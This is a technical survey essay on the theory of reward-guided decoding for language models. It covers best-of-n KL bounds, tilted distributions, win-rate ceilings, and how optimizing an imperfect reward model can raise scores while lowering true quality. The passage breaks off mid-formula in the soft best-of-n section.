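# What theoretical guarantees for reward-guided decoding promise

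## The setting and the kinds of guarantee

Reward-guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model while it generates text, without changing the model's weights. A separate scoring function rates finished or unfinished candidate texts, and the decoder (the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text) uses the ratings to choose what to keep. Developers use these methods to get more helpful or more accurate answers without further training. Theorists have proved many results about them. Some bound how far the output drifts from what the model would otherwise have written, and others bound the ratings, which are not the same as the quality of the text.

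### Scores and true quality

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the text so far. A policy is any rule that maps a prompt to a distribution over responses. The unmodified model that proposes text is the base model, written $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ because many papers call it the reference policy. Adding a decoder to the base model gives another policy.

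The true reward is the quality one wants in a response. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) gives agreement with human preference and whether a proof passes a checker as examples. The decoder cannot observe the true reward, so it uses a reward model, a learned score that approximates it imperfectly. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) doubt that a numerical true reward means much when people only state which of two responses they prefer. They instead use the win rate, the probability that a response beats one drawn from the base model, with ties counting half.

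A reward model can look accurate and still be dangerous to optimize. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, shown here with illustrative numbers added. Suppose the base model writes a good response 99% of the time and one of many bad responses 1% of the time. The true reward is 0 for good responses and −1 for bad ones. The reward model scores good responses correctly but gives bad ones +1. Its mean squared error on samples from the base model is 0.01 × 2² = 0.04. But the bad responses are the only ones that score above 0, so a decoder that searches for high scores will find them.

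### Three families of decoder

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest reward-guided decoding method. The decoder draws n complete responses independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. It needs only sampling and scoring, so it works even on a model available only through a commercial interface. Its only parameter is n. At n = 1 the output is an ordinary sample from the base model, and a larger n gives higher scores but requires more generation and causes more drift from the base model.

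In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a second network, the prefix scorer, to predict the average reward a partial text will earn if the base model finishes it. Such a predictor is called a value function. At each step, controlled decoding takes the base model's probability for each possible next token, multiplies it by the exponential of a constant times the prefix score of the text with that token added, renormalizes and samples. Other authors' value functions average exp(reward/β) instead of the reward itself, which changes the distribution the decoder samples from.

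Value-guided search works with larger blocks of text. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps several partial solutions to a mathematics problem, samples a few blocks that continue each one, and retains the continuations that a value model rates highest. Blocks of 4,096 tokens worked best. The value model estimates the probability that a small reasoning model would finish the partial solution correctly. The search can return the completed solution with the highest score, but a vote weighted by the scores did much better. *KARL* (2026), a paper on knowledge agents, applies the same search with a small language model as the value model.

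The families overlap. Mudgal's group also has a blockwise variant in which the decoder samples several continuations of fixed length and keeps the one with the highest score. If the block is as long as the whole response and the scorer rates finished texts with the reward model, this variant is the same as best-of-n.

### KL divergence and the tilted distribution

All of these methods change the distribution of the output. The usual measure of how much is the KL divergence,

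$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

with the prompt left out of the notation. It is the average log-ratio of new to old probability, taken over texts from the new policy. It equals zero when the two distributions coincide and is positive otherwise. A policy that always returned one particular text, to which the base model gives a probability of one in a million, would have a divergence of log(1,000,000), about 13.8. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, explain why people want the number small: a policy close to the base model largely keeps the base model's abilities.

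Much of the theory therefore starts from an objective that pays for reward and charges for divergence:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A larger β means less change. (Conventions differ, and this trips people up. Dandapanthula's group writes 1/β for the weight on the penalty, so that their large β means strong optimization, and Mudgal's group puts a weight λ on the reward.)

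The best policy for this objective has a closed form. Define the tilted distribution as base probability times exp(reward/β), normalized:

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Now put that into the objective. The terms in $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ cancel, and what remains is

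$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π is the tilted distribution. So the tilted distribution is the unique maximizer, and any other policy falls short by exactly

$$J_\beta(\pi_\beta)-J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

This completes the proof, which appears in nearly the same form in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026). It needs no calculus, only that KL divergence is never negative and that Z is finite, which is always true when the reward has an upper bound. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula through statistical physics and control theory and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

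The identity turns an optimization problem into a sampling problem. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that a decoder does well on the objective exactly when it samples from something close to the tilted distribution. The identity is an equation rather than a bound, and it applies to any policy with finite divergence from the base model, including best-of-n.

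But it holds for any reward one puts in. In the example above with β = 0.1, tilting by the reward model gives the bad responses weight 0.01 × e¹⁰, about 220, against 0.99 for the good ones, so the tilted distribution produces bad responses 99.6% of the time. A decoder that samples exactly from this distribution has zero shortfall on the reward model's objective, while the untouched base model falls short by 0.53. When the true reward is used in the same objective, the decoder falls short by 1.45 and the base model by only 0.009.

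### Four things a theorem can bound

Guarantees for reward-guided decoding bound at least four different quantities:

1. Distance from the base model. For best-of-n there is a well-known formula in n alone, which Beirami's group proved to be an upper bound on the KL divergence. It gives the same number for an excellent reward model and for a random one.
2. Score under the given reward model, sometimes net of the KL penalty and sometimes as a win rate. The shortfall identity belongs here whenever r is the reward model.
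3. Regret in true reward: how far the decoder falls below some comparator policy in the quality one actually wants.
4. Computation, which Huang and colleagues count as the number of responses the decoder draws from the base model and scores.

A bound on one of these does not by itself imply anything about the others. Computation is the easiest to separate. A decoder can sample exactly from a tilted distribution by drawing whole responses and rejecting most of them. Its score guarantee is then as strong as such a guarantee can be, but it may need an impractical amount of computation. In one test, Rohatgi and colleagues prompted a small model for a sentence without the letter "e", and only 6 of 10,000 responses qualified, or about one in 1,700. The number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

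The gap between score and true reward is more worrying, because keeping the divergence small does not close it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reward model's scores are heavy-tailed under the base model, meaning that the probability of a high score falls more slowly than exponentially, then some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. For example, suppose the probability of a score above t is 1/t², so that scores above 10,000 turn up once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces them once in 1,000 responses, and leaves everything else in proportion, raises the average score by about 20 with a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.01. If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most 0.001, since 999 responses in 1,000 still come from the old distribution.

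This counterexample shows that the inference can fail, but it doesn't predict that it will fail in practice. The two reward models that Kwa's group tested appeared mostly light-tailed. The group also proves that when the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality, without limit if true quality is unbounded. Independence is a strong assumption, and the group thinks real reward models violate it.

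To get from the first two kinds of guarantee to the third, one has to add something about the reward model's accuracy. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, show what the full bill looks like. Their bound on regret gives credit for the gain in reward-model score, then charges for having only finitely many samples, for how little probability the base model gives to the best policy's responses (its coverage), and for the reward model's error multiplied by a measure of distance. The multiplication is the important part. If ε is the root-mean-square error of the reward model $\hat r$ on samples from the base model, and $r^*$ is the true reward, then the average error on the decoder's own output satisfies

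$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\hat r-r^*|\;\le\;\sqrt{1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\;\cdot\;\varepsilon,$$

where 1 + χ² is the average, over the decoder's output, of the probability ratio itself rather than its logarithm. In the example, ε is 0.2 and the square root is about 10, so the inequality allows an average error of about 2. The actual error is 1.99. The reward model was off by 0.02 on average before decoding, and decoding made that a hundred times worse.

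### Reading a bound

Regret is measured against a comparator, which differs between papers. Hsu and colleagues use the policy that maximizes true reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues use the distribution tilted by the true reward and include the KL penalty in the regret, so their regret values are not on the same scale as Hsu's. In Huang's theorems the comparator can be any policy, but the bound gets worse as the base model covers that policy less well. Zero regret against the base model is trivial to achieve by sampling from it.

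The choice of target can even change whether best-of-n is judged optimal. Huang's group measures expected true reward, assumes the reward model has a small squared error, and concludes that best-of-n is suboptimal in general. Sriraman and Block measure win rate, assume the reward model rarely misorders a pair of typical responses, and conclude that best-of-n is optimal with a well-chosen n. Both conclusions are correct, since the theorems have different premises, and Sriraman and Block themselves show that a small pairwise error does not guarantee low regret in expected reward.

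The best-of-n theorem in Huang's paper requires n to exceed a certain expression times "a sufficiently large constant", and the regret bound holds up to another constant factor. Such a result describes scaling, which can differ between methods. If the reward model's error ε falls eightfold, a bound proportional to ε falls eightfold, while one proportional to ε^(2/3) falls fourfold. But the result can't be used to choose between n = 16 and n = 1,600.

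A typical lower bound shows that a method does badly for at least one combination of base model, reward model and true reward. This rules out a better general theorem, but it doesn't show that any deployed system resembles the bad case. According to Sriraman and Block, in Huang's own experiments well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the more complicated method that is better under the worst-case theory.

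Some quantities in the bound are hard to measure. Reward-model scores and sample counts are easy, but coverage depends on a comparator that nobody has, and the reward model's error depends on true rewards, so measuring it requires labels. Huang's best choice of n depends on both coverage and this error, separately for each prompt. Dandapanthula's group concedes that its key assumption, that the true reward lies within a set distance of the reward model, typically cannot be verified. Labeling responses from the base model may not help much. In the 1% example, an expert who grades 50 of its responses has a 60% chance of seeing no bad ones, and would then measure the reward model's error as exactly zero.

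## How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Distance from the base model is the easiest of these quantities to bound for best-of-n. The reward model affects this distance only through how it ranks the responses, so one can work out the whole output distribution by hand without knowing whether the ranking is good.

### The distribution of the winner

For a fixed prompt, we assume for now that no two responses get the same score. We can then line up the responses from lowest score to highest along the interval from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability under the base model. A uniformly random point lands in each response's segment with that response's probability, so picking a point this way is the same as sampling from the base model. Best-of-n picks n points and returns the response whose segment contains the rightmost one.

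The rightmost of n points lies below t only if all n of them do, which has probability tⁿ. So if a response's segment runs from a to b, best-of-n returns it with probability

$$\pi^{(n)}(y)=b^n-a^n.$$

Here b is the probability that a draw from the base model scores no higher than y, and a is the probability that it scores lower. If the base model gives three responses probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from worst to best, then best-of-n with n = 4 returns them with probabilities 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59.

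Now suppose that every segment is extremely short, so that the responses form a continuum. The rightmost point V has density $nv^{n-1}$, while a single uniform point has density 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio, log n + (n−1)·E[log V]. The negative logarithm of a uniform draw is an exponential random variable with mean 1, and −log V is the smallest of n of these, which has mean 1/n. The result is

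$$\widetilde{\mathrm{KL}}_n=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.19 at n = 2, 1.20 at n = 8, 3.17 at n = 64 and 5.24 at n = 512, measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. These sizes make sense because best-of-n roughly samples from the top 1/n of the distribution, and sampling from exactly that slice would give a divergence of log n.

### From an equation to an upper bound

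For several years people used this formula as an equation. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), by Stiennon and colleagues, lists a dozen or so best-of-n policies with their divergences, all computed from the formula. The same paper's final policies trained by reinforcement learning had moved 14 and 18 nats from their starting models. By the formula, best-of-n would need more than 3 million samples to move 14. (Stiennon's group also sampled at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that shifts probability toward likelier tokens. The formula measures distance from that sharpened distribution, and the distance from the original model can be larger.)

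OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post by Hilton and Gao, calls the formula exact if the distribution has "no point masses", meaning that no single outcome has positive probability. Every response a language model can write has positive probability, so the condition never strictly holds. Later users of the formula tended to omit this condition. For example, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), by Scheurer and colleagues, lists the formula's value for best-of-64, 3.17 nats, in the same column as divergences that the group measured by sampling.

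The segment picture shows why the formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved. Two points can land at different places in the same segment and produce the same text. Best-of-n pushes the winning point to the right even within its segment, and the formula counts that push as drift, though it has no effect on the output. Written out, the formula equals the true divergence plus a leftover term, which is the average over winning responses of

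$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{position of the winning point within its segment}\,\big\|\,\text{uniform position}\big).$$

The leftover is a KL divergence, so it is never negative. The bound therefore holds for every prompt, every n and every ranking.

Their example with two outcomes shows how large the gap between the formula and the true divergence can get. The base model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reward model prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ. At n = 8, the true divergence is 0.67 and the formula gives 1.20. As n grows, the probability of returning 1 approaches 1 and the true divergence approaches log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value increases without limit.

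*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same bound in a way that also covers continuous outputs, such as images from diffusion models. The proof starts from exponential random variables. An increasing function can turn an exponential variable into a score with any distribution, and because it preserves order, it turns the largest of n exponentials into the highest of n scores. The KL divergence between the largest of n exponentials and a single one is exactly log n − (n−1)/n. By the data processing inequality, applying the same operation to two distributions, even a random operation, can't increase their KL divergence. Going from exponential to score and then from score to text therefore can't raise the divergence above this value. The divergence stays the same if the scores vary continuously and each score belongs to a single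 response, in which case the old equation is correct.

Mroueh's version also allows ties, provided that best-of-n keeps the base model's proportions among responses with the same score. Breaking ties at random ensures this. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also bounds the divergence of a soft variant, which chooses randomly among the n draws but favors high scores.

### How loose the formula is

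The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. Beirami and colleagues prove that

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{KL}}_n-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\;\le\;2n(n-1)\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^2.$$

The sum is the probability that two independent draws are the same response. Since n draws contain n(n−1)/2 pairs, the gap is at most four times the expected number of matching pairs. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the gap at n = 64 is below 0.01 nats. Most long responses, such as essays and detailed explanations, are far less likely than that, so the formula is accurate enough for them.

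Short factual answers are the natural example of the other extreme. Let ε be the base probability of the highest-scoring response. The true divergence is at most log(1/ε), so once nε is much larger than 1, the gap grows without bound, like log(nε).

Tied scores produce the same effect even when no text repeats. Suppose a program marks each answer pass or fail, half the base model's answers pass, and the decoder breaks ties at random. Best-of-n then changes only the proportion of passes, as in the example with two outcomes, so the divergence stays below 0.69 however varied the answers are.

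For cases between these extremes Beirami's group propose an estimator:

$$d_n(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^n\left[\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{n-1}{n}\right]+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

The second term handles the top response exactly, and the first treats everything below it as a continuum. With the true ε, this is a proven upper bound on the divergence and is tighter than the old formula. But someone running the decoder doesn't know which response is the best possible one, so the estimator uses the base probability of the response that best-of-n returned, averaged over several runs. The group conjectures, without proof, that this average is still an upper bound, and tens of thousands of random numerical trials were consistent with this. In the two-outcome example at n = 8, the estimator gives 0.672, and the exact value is 0.668.

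An estimate of the divergence can be noisy. In one of the group's constructed cases, the base model has five possible outputs. The best has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the divergence levels off near log 4, about 1.4, until n gets close to 10,000 and the decoder starts to find the best output. It then climbs toward log 10,000, about 9.2. A single estimate in that range depends heavily on whether the rare output appeared.

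The tests on a real model used Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and four prompts from the Alpaca dataset. For two prompts with little variety in their answers, such as "What is the capital of France?", the old formula was loose even at n around 20, and the estimator stayed very close to the tighter bound. The group repeated the exercise with short and long translation prompts. I would not infer much from these tests about how often the formula fails, since the group picked the Alpaca prompts to illustrate the point. The scores were also unusual. One was the response's log-probability under the base model, which makes the most likely response win and ε as large as it can be. The other rewarded shorter responses.

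Published comparisons that plotted best-of-n's reward against the formula overstated its drift from the base model, so its true tradeoff between reward and drift is no worse than it appears in the plots.

### No response more than n times as likely

KL divergence is an average, but someone worried about a particular response wants a bound on that response's probability. Best-of-n can return a response only if it appears among the n draws, which happens with probability at most n times its base probability. So best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. The same bound holds for any set of responses and for any rule that returns one of the n draws, however bad the reward model is.

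For continuous scores, *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) gives the exact ratio of a response's probability under best-of-n to its probability under the base model. The ratio is n times the (n−1)th power of the probability that a base draw scores no higher than that response. A response with the top score therefore becomes n times as likely, while at n = 8 a response with the median score becomes one-sixteenth as likely.

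This bound is more reassuring when the base model rarely produces bad responses. If the base model writes dangerous instructions once in 100,000 responses, best-of-64 does so at most 64 times in 100,000. But in the earlier example, 1% of the base model's responses are bad and the reward model scores them highest. At n = 64, the bound allows 64% bad responses, and the actual rate is 47%.

Both promises weaken in blockwise best-of-n, where the decoder chooses among n continuations of B tokens at a time. Each block adds at most the formula's value to the divergence, and the log-ratios of successive blocks add up. Beirami and colleagues therefore get

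$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_B^{(n)}\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\mathbb{E}\left[\left\lceil\frac{|y|}{B}\right\rceil\right]\left(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right),$$

where |y| is the response's length in tokens and the average runs over the decoder's own output. It makes no difference where the block scores come from.

For a response of 512 tokens split into 16 blocks of 32, with n = 4, the bound is 10.2 nats, compared with 0.64 for choosing among four whole responses. Choosing among whole responses would need an n of about 72,000 before the formula reached 10.2. This is why blockwise selection can use a much smaller n, which Beirami's group put at roughly a tenth for a similar tradeoff between reward and divergence. The worst-case guarantee is weaker, however, because the ratio can reach n in every block, which allows a ratio of 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, over the whole response.

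The KL bound also becomes loose when blocks are very short. The next token is often highly predictable, so the n draws frequently coincide, and the formula overstates the drift when they do.

### Does a small divergence preserve abilities?

Beirami's group cite *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) for the claim that a small divergence preserves the base model's abilities. *InfAlign* argues from theory that a KL penalty during training lets a model learn a new task while keeping its core capabilities. The proof covers log-linear models, in which the log-probability of a response is, up to normalization, a weighted sum of fixed features. Large language models are not log-linear, and best-of-n involves no training, so the proof does not apply directly.

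Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, such as "the answer is correct". Mroueh bounds this distance for best-of-n, along with the KL divergence in the reverse direction. That divergence averages over the base model's responses, so it heavily penalizes any that best-of-n makes very unlikely.

| n | KL divergence, at most | Change in the probability of any event, at most | Reverse KL divergence, at most |
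|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.65 | 4.9 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.92 | 59 |
| 512 | 5.24 | 0.99 | 505 |

At n = 2, the guarantee limits the drop in accuracy on a task to 25 percentage points. At n = 64, it allows almost any change. Suppose the base model answers a type of question correctly 90% of the time, and the reward model scores wrong answers higher, perhaps because they are shorter. Best-of-64 is then correct only if all 64 draws are correct, which happens about once in 850 tries. The ability is almost entirely lost at a divergence of 2.3 nats from the base model.

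That is a worst case, and it would be strange to deploy a reward model that consistently prefers wrong answers. Best-of-n also has some advantages. Its bound holds for each prompt separately, while a KL penalty in training usually controls only an average over prompts. The weights don't change, so setting n back to 1 completely restores the original behavior. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need around 60,000 samples to move that far. This is decent evidence that moving a few nats often does no harm on the task being optimized, but it doesn't tell us about the effect on other abilities.

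Evidence on other abilities is thinner and comes from training. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports capability loss on some tasks and not others after a form of preference training in which the average divergence stayed below 0.1 nats per token. At 0.08 nats per token, a 100-token response drifts by 8 nats in total, well beyond best-of-512. The divergence was also measured on only one task, text extraction, and may have been larger elsewhere. The result therefore shows the risk of confusing per-token with per-response divergence more than it shows that best-of-n would cause similar losses.

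The divergence bound supports the modest claim that best-of-n can't change much on any prompt when n is small. At the values of n where best-of-n is most useful, whether it preserves an ability depends on which responses the reward model scores highly.

### The ceiling on the win rate

The sample count also limits how often best-of-n can beat the base model. Suppose best-of-n chooses from n base-model responses and competes against one more. All n + 1 are independent draws from the same model, so without ties each is equally likely to have the highest score. The extra response wins only if it scores highest, which has probability 1/(n+1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1).

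Ties can only lower this. Suppose the opponent ties for the top score with k of the other draws. Under the usual convention it gets half a win. If one broke the tie at random instead, it would win with probability 1/(k+1), which is at most a half. Random tie-breaking gives the opponent exactly 1/(n+1) overall, so the half-win convention gives it at least that much, and

$$\text{win rate of best-of-}n\;\le\;\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

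The ceiling on the win rate is 80% at n = 4 and 98.5% at n = 64. Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate is close to this ceiling when the base model rarely draws the same response twice, and that for very large n it falls short by half the base model's probability of producing the top response. In the two-outcome example, the win rate levels off at 75% because the base model writes the preferred answer half the time.

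In this theorem, the same reward model selects the response and judges whether it wins. If the reward model gave every draw a fresh random score, best-of-64 would still win 98.5% of comparisons by those scores, though its responses would have exactly the base model's distribution. Its win rate under the true reward would be 50%. Balashankar and colleagues evaluate their experiments with a separate judge, and Sriraman and Block define the win rate by the true reward.

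Measuring the win rate under an outside judge doesn't always require new responses. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) starts from recorded comparisons between two base-model responses and corrects for how much more likely best-of-n is to produce the first one. The simplest version of the idea weights each comparison by that probability ratio, which can be estimated from base-model samples alone, though with some bias when the number of samples is finite. The weights become very uneven as n grows. By Mroueh's bound on the average squared ratio, n²/(2n−1), a thousand recorded comparisons could be only as informative as about 31 equally weighted ones at n = 64.

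## How much reward best-of-n gains for its divergence

Several groups have argued that best-of-n is nearly optimal, meaning that no policy with the same KL divergence from the base model scores much higher on the reward. Each group proves this under different conditions, but the reward is always the score that the decoder uses to select a response.

### The best possible score

The shortfall identity already tells us which policy to compare against. Suppose a policy π has the same divergence from the base model as the tilted distribution $\pi_\beta$. The penalties in the objective then cancel, which leaves

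$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The right side is never negative, so no policy at this divergence scores higher than the tilted distribution. The equation also implies that such a policy with almost the same score must be almost the same distribution. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this as a lemma and builds its main theorem on it.

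To see how close best-of-n comes, let the reward of a response be its rank, meaning the fraction of base-model responses that score lower. If there are no ties and every single response is very unlikely, the ranks of base-model responses are uniform between 0 and 1, and a policy's average rank is its win rate. By the earlier formulas, best-of-4 has an average rank of 0.800 and a divergence of 0.636. The tilted distribution has density proportional to $e^{cu}$ with c = 1/β, which gives

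$$\text{average rank}=\frac{1}{1-e^{-c}}-\frac1c,\qquad \mathrm{KL}=c\cdot(\text{average rank})-\log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

A divergence of 0.636 requires c ≈ 4.92, which gives an average rank of 0.804. The best possible policy at this divergence therefore wins 80.4% of comparisons, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, prove the two formulas for any reward that varies continuously and gives each response its own score. The gap in win rate is largest at n = 2, at 0.9 percentage points, and falls to about 0.0002 percentage points by n = 64.

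Best-of-n multiplies the base probability of a response at rank u by $nu^{n-1} = n\,e^{(n-1)\log u}$, so it is exactly a tilted distribution with log u as the reward and β = 1/(n−1). When n is large, nearly all the probability is close to u = 1, where log u is almost equal to u − 1, so tilting by log u gives almost the same distribution as tilting by u.

Like Sriraman and Block, Gui's group chose the win rate because pairwise comparisons show only the order of responses. They concede that the win rate is the wrong target when rewards have a meaningful scale, since it counts narrow and huge wins equally.

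### When the size of the score matters

Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, while the tilted distribution depends on their sizes. The two can therefore differ a lot when the goal is a high average reward.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* gives an exact condition for best-of-n and tilting to coincide when scores are continuous. Best-of-n reweights responses by a power of their rank, F(r), and tilting reweights them by $e^{r/\beta}$. These match only if F is an exponential function, which means that the scores have a maximum b and the distance b − r follows an exponential distribution. If that distance has mean s, best-of-n is exactly optimal at every n, with β = s/(n−1).

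Few rewards look like that. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), by Verdun and colleagues, has an example with three possible responses in which best-of-n stays well below the optimum until n reaches about 50. Here are the numbers for n = 5, next to the tilted distribution with the same divergence of 0.60:

| Response | Reward | Base model | Best-of-5 | Tilted distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
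| Worst | 0.016 | 75% | 24% | 41% |
| Middle | 0.164 | 20% | 54% | 18% |
| Best | 0.820 | 5% | 23% | 41% |
| Average reward | | 0.086 | 0.277 | 0.373 |

Best-of-5 mostly makes the middle response more common, which adds little reward, so it achieves two thirds of the largest reward improvement possible at the same divergence. By win rate, the middle response would be a good outcome because it always beats the worst one.

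### Very long responses

Yang's group prove a result about average reward, but only for a very simple language model. Each of the m tokens in a response is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and the reward is a sum of bounded per-token scores. The number of samples grows exponentially with length, as $n=e^{m\delta}$. As m grows, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution with divergence mδ goes to zero *when divided by m*.

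The argument uses token frequencies. In a long random sequence of m tokens, a set of frequencies q that differs from the base model's frequencies p has probability of about $e^{-m\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)}$. With $e^{m\delta}$ draws, the samples include nearly every set of frequencies within a divergence of δ from p and almost none beyond it. The tilted distribution's frequencies score best within that range, so best-of-n finds them. The lemma then implies that, because the rewards are nearly equal, the distributions are too.

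Dividing by m weakens the conclusion, because the theorem would still hold if the total divergence grew like √m. The sample count is also a problem. At δ = 0.1, a response of 100 tokens needs 22,000 draws, and one of 200 tokens needs 485 million. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* replaces independent tokens with a Markov chain, in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones, and lets the reward depend on adjacent states of the chain. It reaches the same per-token conclusion.

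The simulations by Yang's group are more encouraging than the theorem. For random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, with random rewards, the divergence between best-of-n and the optimum stayed below 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outcomes, they reported only that it stayed below 0.5, which is consistent with the three-response example.

Mroueh offers a bound for finite n that assumes nothing about tokens, only that rewards lie between −M and M. With β set so that the tilted distribution has divergence log n,

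$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{(n)}\|\pi_\beta)\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\pi}{n}}\;\frac{M}{\beta}\left(e^{2M/\beta}-1\right).$$

This bound can't show that best-of-n approaches the optimum, because β shrinks as n grows and the right side increases despite its factor of 1/√n. The log-ratio between the tilted distribution and the base model is at most 2M/β everywhere and averages log n, so $e^{2M/\beta}$ is at least n. Whatever the reward, the right side is at least 2.6 nats at n = 4 and 41 nats at n = 64, and it keeps growing. For uniform ranks at n = 4, it is about 360,000 nats, while the true divergence is 0.42.

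### The square-root ceiling

Mroueh's other results are more useful, because they limit what any policy can gain. Let μ be the average reward of the base model. No policy beats the tilted distribution on the penalized objective, whose maximum is β log Z, and rearranging this gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mu\;\le\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r-\mu)/\beta}\right]$$

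for every β. Now assume that the rewards of base-model responses are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ: for every t, the logarithm of the average of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ is at most σ²t²/2. Roughly, extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The last term is then at most σ²/(2β). The best choice of β is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mu\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

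This square-root ceiling has the same shape as the curves that experimenters had already found for both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and Mroueh argues that a better algorithm cannot get past it. Doubling the ceiling takes four times the divergence, so someone using n = 8 would have to raise n to about 335.

If the rewards are exactly normal, tilting shifts their mean by σ²/β without changing their spread, which reaches the ceiling exactly. Best-of-4 gains 1.03σ, or 91% of its 1.13σ ceiling, and best-of-64 gains 2.34σ, or 93% of its 2.52σ ceiling. Both are close to the ceiling, though not as close as the win-rate result might suggest. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a related approximation in which, under strong assumptions, best-of-n resembles a tilted distribution with β close to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\log n}$.

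Any bounded reward is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half its range. Mroueh considers boundedness unrealistic because the last layer of a typical reward model can output any number. If the reward has somewhat heavier, sub-gamma tails, the ceiling on the gain includes an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. For example, if rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation 1, best-of-64 raises the average reward by 3.74, while the square-root term alone would allow only 2.52.

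If the reward has tails heavier than exponential, there is no upper limit on the reward that can be gained for a given divergence. The average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is infinite for every β, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist.

### Soft best-of-n

Plain best-of-n has only one setting, n, and it can miss the optimum at every moderate value of it. Verdun and colleagues add a second setting. Soft best-of-n draws n responses from the base model and then returns response i with probability

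$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}.$$

As β goes to zero this becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as β grows it becomes ordinary sampling. If one holds β fixed and increases n, the output approaches the tilted distribution. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi_{n,\beta})\;\le\;\frac1n\,\sinh^2\!\left(\frac{1}{2\beta}\right),$$

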